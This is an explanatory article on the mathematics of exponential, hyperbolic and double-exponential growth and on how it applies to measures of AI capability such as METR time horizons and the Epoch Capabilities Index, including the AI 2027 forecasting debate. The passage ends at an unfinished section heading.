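# Exponential and hyperbolic growth in AI capability, and how steady growth can end in a sudden transition

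## Growth rates, doubling times and how AI capability is measured

Researchers, investors and journalists often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as exponential. Strictly speaking, a quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. In hyperbolic growth, the best-known faster pattern, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger, and the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, but one that follows such a curve even part of the way can leave people much less time to react than exponential growth would. It therefore matters which pattern fits AI, and for how long.

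*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes the two ends of a wide range of opinion about AI's effects. AI could be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt, or it could bring explosive change within months. Calling the growth exponential does not settle which to expect. Some people take the word to mean a steady, predictable climb, and others a coming break. One British technology entrepreneur described the pattern as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything" to the reporter of Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

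### Level, speed and growth rate

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is. Its speed of increase is the amount it gains per unit of time, and its growth rate is that gain as a share of the level, for example 50 percent a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large.

The table shows three quantities that each start at 100 and gain 50 in the first year. The figure in brackets is the growth rate over the year just ended.

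| Year | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Growth at a rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| 2 | 200 (33%) | 225 (50%) | 240 (60%) |
| 3 | 250 (25%) | 338 (50%) | 408 (70%) |
| 4 | 300 (20%) | 506 (50%) | 734 (80%) |
| 5 | 350 (17%) | 759 (50%) | 1,395 (90%) |

The exponential quantity gains more each year (50, then 75, then about 113), but its growth rate stays constant. "AI progress is accelerating" is therefore ambiguous, because every exponential accelerates in the sense that its yearly gains increase. The dispute about AI is over whether the growth rate itself is rising. The difference is small at first. After two years, the exponential quantity is at 225 and the one with the rising rate is at 240, a gap of less than 7 percent, which a noisy measurement could easily hide.

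Doubling time is another way to express a growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm, so a quantity growing 50 percent a year doubles every 1.7 years regardless of its size. In the table, linear growth takes two years to double the quantity the first time, four more years the second time and eight more the third. When the growth rate rises, the doubling time shrinks. In the table, it falls from 1.7 years at the first year's rate to 1.1 years at the fifth year's rate.

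Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every fixed exponential. The quantity in the last column would meet this definition if its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a year forever, even though the quantity would always remain finite. Growth whose rate rises towards a ceiling is not super-exponential. For example, if the rate rises from 50 percent but never passes 60, an exponential growing at 70 percent a year will eventually overtake the quantity and stay ahead. A few years of rising growth rates are therefore consistent with super-exponential growth but do not prove it.

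### Why the charts use a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary chart an exponential and a faster curve both sweep upwards, and the eye struggles to tell them apart. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. In effect the chart shows the logarithm of the level, and for an exponential that starts at A₀ this is

log A(t) = log A₀ + t · log(1 + g),

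a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. In base-10 logarithms, the exponential quantity in the table climbs 0.176 every year. The quantity with the rising rate climbs 0.176, 0.204, 0.230, 0.255 and 0.279, so its line bends upwards, and the linear quantity's line bends down. An upward bend on a logarithmic plot means a rising growth rate. A straight line there, however steep, means a constant one.

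Multiplying every level by the same number shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope. A measure can therefore be badly wrong about levels and still right about the growth rate, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total used to train one model. Developers can increase it by using better chips or spending more on chips.

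Researchers measure algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, by how much compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. The classic example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If a later method matches its score on the ImageNet picture collection with half the training compute, efficiency on that task has doubled. The comparison is straightforward for performance that older methods reached, but researchers have to extrapolate how much compute those methods would have needed for abilities that none of them had at any affordable scale.

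Effective compute is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. On a logarithmic plot the contributions add up, so if each grows at a constant rate, their product does too, and the line is straight. The line could also stay straight if a slowdown in chip purchases and a speed-up in algorithmic progress cancelled out. Effective compute can't be measured directly, and Genewein and colleagues point out that each factor is uncertain and the uncertainties compound.

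### The time horizon

Compute measures what goes into AI systems. The best-known attempt to measure what they can do, on a scale where doubling is meaningful, comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50 percent of the time.

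METR's researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for speed, and used its own staff for the very short ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

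AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For each model, METR fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies that the model would succeed on about one in five tasks that take people just under four hours.

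Last, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth in METR's chart is an empirical finding, not an assumption built into the method, because release dates are not used to estimate any single horizon.

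A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI can work alone. On tasks it gets right, the AI is typically several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for someone new to the job, closer to a freelancer than to an engineer who knows the code. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

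Horizon estimates for single models are not very precise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, but typically only about four human attempts at each, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 29 percent of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. In it, a plausible systematic error moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times change by less than 10 percent in every variation.

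An error that grows with task length could change the slope of the trend line. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so their lengths are estimated. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the apparent growth rate of recent models is also wrong, and any argument about acceleration depends on those models. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 2026 suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

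### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure that recurs in the debate is broader but has no natural units. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks stop being informative within a few years at most, once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to join many of these short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. This makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The research group Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks.

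The formula resembles METR's:

expected score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent, and on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, about 35. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. It uses no release dates and no figures for compute.

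Epoch AI sets the ECI scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentage differences in ECI are meaningless. GPT-5 is 15 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale, but the same model was 35 to 46 percent above it on the scale of the 2025 paper, where GPT-5 had 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 and 1.97. Only differences in points can be converted from one scale to the other, and even their size depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

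So it makes no sense to ask whether ECI is growing exponentially in the way that compute is. It can, however, be set beside the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that one predicts the other fairly well, through

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58),

with C on the 2025 scale. Each gain of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the capability score went from 1.60 to 2.65, which the formula turns into a rise from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours, nearly fiftyfold. A straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon can thus be the same progress on two different axes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by taking the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any trend, and leaving ECI as it is. An exponential curve through the logged horizons then stands for something much faster than exponential growth in hours.

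The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would therefore move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down.

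### Inputs, capability and effects

Compute and algorithmic progress are inputs, while time horizons and ECI are capability scores. People usually care about a third thing, the effect on the world, such as work done, research sped up and jobs changed. Growth in one need not have the same shape as growth in another. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points on some capability scale, exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

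Capability is just as loosely related to its effects. METR cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI is at least 98 percent reliable, and an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix.

One effect of AI feeds back into its inputs, because AI can do AI research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself. This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that includes cases where AI does only part of the work.

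Good did not specify how much better each new machine would be, so his argument leaves open whether the growth rate rises. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a present-day version in which AI systems with a higher ECI supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and raises ECI again. Davidson takes METR's recent results as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken this feedback loop.

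## Growth whose rate rises: the mathematics of hyperbolic growth

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. The simplest equation with that property is

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the level of the quantity that is growing, such as a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is increasing at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on the level. When p = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. Doubling the level doubles the speed when p = 1 and quadruples it when p = 2.

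Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). This rate stays at k when p is 1 and rises with A when p is above 1.

### Solving the equation

For p = 1 the solution is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. Its doubling time is always ln 2 / k.

For p above 1, it helps to write p = 1 + ε, so that ε (epsilon) is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. Moving every A to one side of the equation and integrating gives

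A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εkt.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it reaches zero at a definite date. A^(−ε) is 1 divided by A^ε, and it can only reach zero if A becomes infinite. In terms of the initial growth rate g₀ = kA₀^ε, the solution is

A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), with t* = 1/(εg₀).

The date t* is the finite-time singularity. Since any moment can serve as the start, the time left until t* is always 1/(ε × the current growth rate). A quantity now growing at 50 percent a year reaches the singularity in two years if p = 2, four years if p = 1.5 and twenty years if p = 1.1. A small error in the exponent can therefore change the calculated date greatly, especially when p is close to 1.

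Growth with any exponent p above 1 reaches a singularity, however close p is to 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that, with A₀ and k both equal to 1, the singularity falls at t = n. It falls at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1 and t = 100 for 1.01. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity "recedes farther and farther into the future", and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential only when the exponent is exactly 1. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent as low as 2 was enough for a singularity.

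### A slow start and a very fast finish

Suppose p = 2 and the initial growth rate is 10 percent a year, which puts the singularity at year 10. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same level and keeps growing at 10 percent. The rates are continuous, so the exponential gains slightly more than 10 percent each year.

| Year | Hyperbolic level | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year | Exponential level |
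|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 1.65 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | 2.46 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 2.69 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 10,000% | 2.72 |

The hyperbola doubles by the time half the period before the singularity has passed. It reaches 10 times its starting level after 90 percent of that period and 100 times after 99 percent. The exponential takes 46 years to reach 100 times its starting level.

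After two years, the curves still differ by less than 3 percent. Moravec gives a curve of exactly this form in his earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, and writes that for a while it "might be mistaken for exponential".

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long, or half as long when p = 2. In the table, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... adds up to 10.

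In general, if the first doubling takes a time D, the singularity comes at D / (1 − 2^(−ε)).

The doubling time of a hyperbola falls linearly with time. Downey notes this in *The World Population Singularity* for curves of the form a/(b − x), which is the case p = 2. In that case, each doubling takes half the time left until x reaches b. With other exponents the fraction differs, but the doubling time still falls linearly.

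The idea that each doubling takes less time than the last entered the AI debate through AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. One of its appendices, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), extrapolates METR's time horizon and gives a 40 to 45 percent probability to a version in which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

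With a rounder 4 months for the first doubling, the rule works out as follows.

| Doublings | Total rise | Each doubling 10% shorter | Fixed 4-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 26 months | 40 months |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 35 months | 80 months |
| 30 | about a billion-fold | 38 months | 120 months |
| No limit | infinite | 40 months | never |

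This is hyperbolic growth with p of about 1.15, slightly above the exponential's p of 1. It completes its first five doublings less than four months ahead of the exponential, but it reaches its singularity at month 40, when the exponential has grown 1,024-fold.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes under the name titotal turned the 10 percent rule into a formula and used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030. The result was a negative, partly imaginary number of hours, because 2030 fell after the singularity, where the bracket in the solution is negative and the formula is meaningless.

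titotal also pointed out that the date of the singularity depends only on the first doubling time and on how fast doublings shrink. An AI that started with a time horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. To titotal this was a sign of a badly chosen curve. The group behind the scenario answered in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of doubling goes with how capable the AI already is.

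Both are right about the mathematics. If the initial growth rate g₀ stays fixed, the starting level drops out of t* = 1/(εg₀). If k stays fixed, a lower starting level means slower initial growth and a longer time to divergence. For example, if a 15-minute horizon doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling is faster so that the curve diverges after 45 months, then ten doublings earlier the horizon was about one second, the doubling time was about 13 months, and divergence was 129 months away. AI Futures Project's reading is the one that follows from dA/dt = kA^p, where the level determines the growth rate. It avoids the absurd conclusion that the starting level doesn't affect the time to divergence, but it isn't evidence that AI follows the curve.

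The amount of shrinkage matters more. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, said he now gives about 90 percent weight to super-exponential growth in time horizons, but considers a wide range of strengths possible. If each doubling took 99 percent as long as the last, growth would technically be super-exponential, but there would be too few doublings for the effect to build up. If the first doubling took 4 months, a 1,024-fold rise would take 38 months instead of 40, and the singularity would be 33 years away.

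Lifland also tried to estimate the shrinkage by judging how much harder some jumps are than others. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks implied a factor of about 0.93 per doubling. Comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one shrank by these factors, the singularity would come at month 57 and month 13 respectively. (AI Futures Project applies its factor to effective compute rather than to months, but the arithmetic is the same as long as effective compute grows exponentially.) The two factors are inconsistent with a single fixed factor, and therefore with a single value of p. The group kept the simple form, with a median factor of 0.92, because it found nothing better that was equally simple.

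### A rising growth rate does not imply a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth whose rate keeps rising does not have to end in a singularity if dA/dt is not proportional to a power of A.

Ord replaces the power by a general function, dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity:

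t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite and f stays positive as A increases, the model has a singularity. Ord calls the finite-integral requirement the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p with p above 1, the integral is finite and equals the t* found earlier. For p = 1, it grows without bound, like the logarithm of A, so A stays finite at every finite time.

Super-exponential growth requires less. It is enough that f(A)/A, the growth rate, rises beyond every fixed value as A increases. Some functions satisfy this and still fail the blow-up condition. Ord's main example is

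dA/dt = A log A.

When dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises slowly but without limit as A grows. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no limit, so A is finite at every date. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), with A₀ above 1. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and it eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential.

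Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so the total time is finite. Under A log A, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings never fit into a finite time.

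Over any range that matters in practice, a double exponential can grow faster than a hyperbola, even though it has no singularity. Suppose the double exponential's first doubling takes 4 months, the second 2, the third 4/3 and so on. Ten doublings then take less than 12 months. A hyperbola that also starts with a 4-month doubling, and whose doublings each take 10 percent less time than the last, needs 26 months. The hyperbola reaches infinity at month 40, but it catches up with the double exponential only after both have doubled more than 12,000 times, which no real quantity does.

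Ord gives another example that looks closer to what an AI company might observe. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If the pattern continued, the level would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Compounding monthly gives about a 310-fold rise in a year, with growth of 120 percent in the twelfth month. This growth is super-exponential but has no singularity.

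A hyperbola would have to accelerate much more sharply. Its doubling time falls in a straight line, and so does 1 divided by its growth rate. If its growth rate rises from 10 percent a month to 20 percent a month over the course of one month, it will reach infinity exactly one month after that.

The table gives some growth laws from Ord's longer list and shows how each affects successive doublings. It omits the constant k and uses p = 1.15 for the 10 percent rule.

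| dA/dt | Successive doublings | Growth of A over time | Super-exponential? | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | each twice as long as the last | linear | No | No |
| √A | each 1.4 times as long | quadratic, like t² | No | No |
| A | all equally long | exponential, e^t | No | No |
| A log A | nth takes roughly 1/n as long as the first | double exponential, e^(e^t) | Yes | No |
| A (log A)² | shrink roughly as 1/n² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes | Yes |
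| A^1.15 | each 10 percent shorter | hyperbolic, about 1/(t* − t)^6.6 | Yes | Yes |
| A² | each half as long | hyperbolic, 1/(t* − t) | Yes | Yes |
| e^A | shrink by an ever larger factor | −log(t* − t) | Yes | Yes |

Squaring the logarithm in A log A is enough to bring the singularity back, as Moravec had also found. Growth can reach a singularity without being hyperbolic. If A grows at the rate A (log A)², its curve climbs faster than any hyperbola near the singularity. At the rate e^A, the curve climbs more slowly than any hyperbola but still reaches infinity in a finite time, with nearly all of its rise in the last instant.

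Economists make a similar distinction under other names. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* calls it a "Type I growth explosion" when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time. The terms come from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which applies the equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ) to an AI that improves itself. In that model, a Type II explosion occurs only if φ, the counterpart of ε, is above zero.

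The power-law equation allows nothing between exponential and singular growth. Even exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge. Among general functions f, a narrow band that includes A log A and its close relatives gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord thinks a process could land in this band if the factors A and log A had different origins. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whose contributions grew with the logarithm of their total number because they learned a little from one another. But small inefficiencies, such as researchers duplicating each other's work, could easily push the process out of the band. Ord would treat this band as a footnote if AI improved continuously. But Ord thinks super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default, because every round of improvement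 takes some minimum time.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the history of technology shows "not just simple exponential growth, but 'double' exponential growth". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the mathematics.

Kurzweil's first model has two variables, the power of computers and the knowledge of how to build them. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds that the resources people devote to computing are also growing exponentially. This makes the growth rate of knowledge rise exponentially too, and knowledge follows a double exponential. The rise in the growth rate comes from outside the feedback between knowledge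 and computing power, and it would stop if resources stopped growing.

In a second derivation, the growth rate of knowledge depends only on knowledge itself. Kurzweil considers dW/dt = W^a, where W is knowledge, and notes that any a above 1 gives a singularity. He rejects this in the appendix because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy, and prefers dW/dt = W + W log W. The logarithm represents a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. Kurzweil assumes the value to each user is proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. In a note, Moravec solves the same equation for W starting at 1 and gets W = e^(e^t − 1).

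The objection to infinite knowledge is weaker than it looks, because finite resources would also stop Kurzweil's preferred curve. Starting from 1 with an initial growth rate of 100 percent a year, that curve passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, in a little over five years. Neither model can hold forever, but that doesn't favour one over the other for the years before it fails.

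Kurzweil also argues from data. The appendix reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. The growth rate therefore rose, but the figures are too coarse to show whether growth was double exponential or hyperbolic. If the doubling time fell from three years to one, its middle value would be about 1.7 years under a double exponential, where it shrinks by equal factors in equal times, and 2 years under a hyperbola, where it shrinks by equal amounts. Both round to 2. Taken as exact, the reported figures fit the hyperbola slightly better, with a singularity around 2055.

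### What a singularity in a model does and does not predict

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a quantity to become infinite. Researchers expect the model to stop matching reality before t*. One familiar reason is a ceiling. An exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, because some opposing effect, too small to notice at first, grows faster than the quantity. The standard equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, that term falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop. Hyperbolic growth can also run into a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues expect this because frictions in finite systems typically reduce growth rates far before the singularity, though nobody knows where they would set in for AI research.

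A hyperbola can still be a good model for a large part of the rise. In the example with p = 2 and a singularity at year 10, a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level would leave the curve roughly right through most of the thousandfold increase. The last tenfold part of that increase, from 100 to 1,000, takes about a month, so the model would fail only near the end, when capability was rising fastest.

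The date t* is therefore most useful as an outer limit. If the model holds, growth reaches every level below the ceiling before t*, but how long before depends on the exponent and the ceiling. With p = 2, the uncapped curve reaches 1,000 times its starting level less than four days before t*. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the curve reaches 1,024 times its starting level 14 months before t*. The model may also fail long before t*. The hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 diverges in 2026, but according to *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, the growth rate peaked in 1962 and then declined.

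The model also can't be used to predict how high the real quantity will go, because dA/dt = kA^p has no term for a ceiling. Researchers must estimate the ceiling from something else, such as the limits of chips, training data or energy. Two processes could follow the same hyperbola for years and then level off at values that differ by a factor of a million.

Measurements over a limited range cannot establish that a singularity lies ahead, because the blow-up condition depends on the values of f(A) all the way to infinity. f(A) can be low over one stretch, making growth slow there, and still be high enough later for the integral to stay finite. Growth can also be hyperbolic for a while and then stop being hyperbolic. Ord concludes that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against, but that neither is conclusive without strong assumptions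 about the form of f. titotal illustrated the problem by fitting two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. Both matched the past almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

### When infinity is an ordinary result

Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but the success rate only reaches 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term borrowed from physics, because the infinity comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one.

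The time horizon may be such a measure. Lifland expects super-exponential growth mainly because an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A quantity that goes from one hour to infinity by a finite date can't have grown exponentially the whole time. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

The AI 2027 forecasters were at first less sure that the horizon would become infinite. In a passage that titotal quotes, they noted that METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms every human. titotal goes further and finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, it would mean a task that takes a person infinite time, and an AI with a thousand-year horizon would already be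 extremely powerful. AI Futures Project accepts that the horizon could stay finite but now thinks this less likely. An AI's success rate might level off above the required threshold, or even rise on longer tasks, where the group's definition allows it more time and compute.

Even if the horizon does become infinite, growth could stay almost exponential for years and bend upwards only near the end. AI Futures Project considers that possible but expects the bend to appear earlier. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, based on experience with coding projects. Longer projects seem to depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, and less on separate pieces of knowledge, so an AI that improves at those skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

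Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long the tasks are. The AI could still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work.

Taking the logarithm of a measure does not change whether it has a singularity, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does log A. It can, however, change whether growth counts as super-exponential. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. Similarly, the same progress can be a straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon.

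For people who have to respond to AI progress, its speed may matter more than the shape of the curve. Ord imagines that AI makes research permanently ten times faster, with no further feedback. If progress was exponential before, it remains exponential, with a growth rate ten times as high and no singularity. Each year would still bring what used to be a decade of progress.

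## How steady exponential growth produces a sudden transition

A quantity can grow exponentially at a constant rate for decades and still cause a change that people experience as sudden. Whether the change counts as sudden depends on which of four meanings of "sudden" they are using.

People who describe a transition as sudden may mean a jump from one system to the next. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures such jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they equal. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 200 at once, that would be a four-year jump.

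People who call a transition sudden may mean that it takes a short time on the calendar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. As AI Impacts summarises his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

A change can also be sudden relative to the institutions that have to deal with it. A change that takes two years is too fast for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law, but not for a company that revises its plans every month. Finally, people call a change sudden when they did not expect it, however long it took.

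Progress in computer chess can count as sudden under one of these meanings and not under another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yet someone who heard about computer chess only when Kasparov lost could reasonably have found the progress sudden.

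An exponential that stays on its trend has no jumps. It can be sudden in the other three ways.

### An exponential has no knee

An exponential has no "knee" where it stops being flat and turns steeply upwards, although an ordinary chart seems to show one. If the chart covers 20 doublings and the final level is at the top, the curve stays in the lowest 3 percent or so of the chart until five doublings before the end. Extending the chart by another 20 doublings moves the apparent bend to the new right-hand end, and the stretch that used to look steep now looks flat. Any two stretches of equal duration have the same shape once they are rescaled vertically, because over a time s the level always grows by a factor of 2^(s/D), where D is the doubling time.

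An exponential curve seems to bend suddenly when it is compared with something of fixed size. Suppose the lilies on a pond double the area they cover every day and fill the pond on day 30. They cover less than 1 percent of it on day 23, 3 percent on day 25 and half on day 29. The lilies double at the same rate throughout, and the last week looks different only because the pond's area is fixed. A pond a thousand times as large would take only ten more days to fill.

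In general, a quantity that doubles every D months takes

D · log₂(b/a)

months to grow from a fraction a of some fixed size to a fraction b of it. Growing from 1 percent to 100 percent takes 6.6 doublings. That is almost four years at a doubling time of 7 months, METR's original estimate for time horizons, and two years at 3.6 months, its estimate of November 2026. How long the quantity had been growing before it reached 1 percent makes no difference.

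### A growing part beside a constant one

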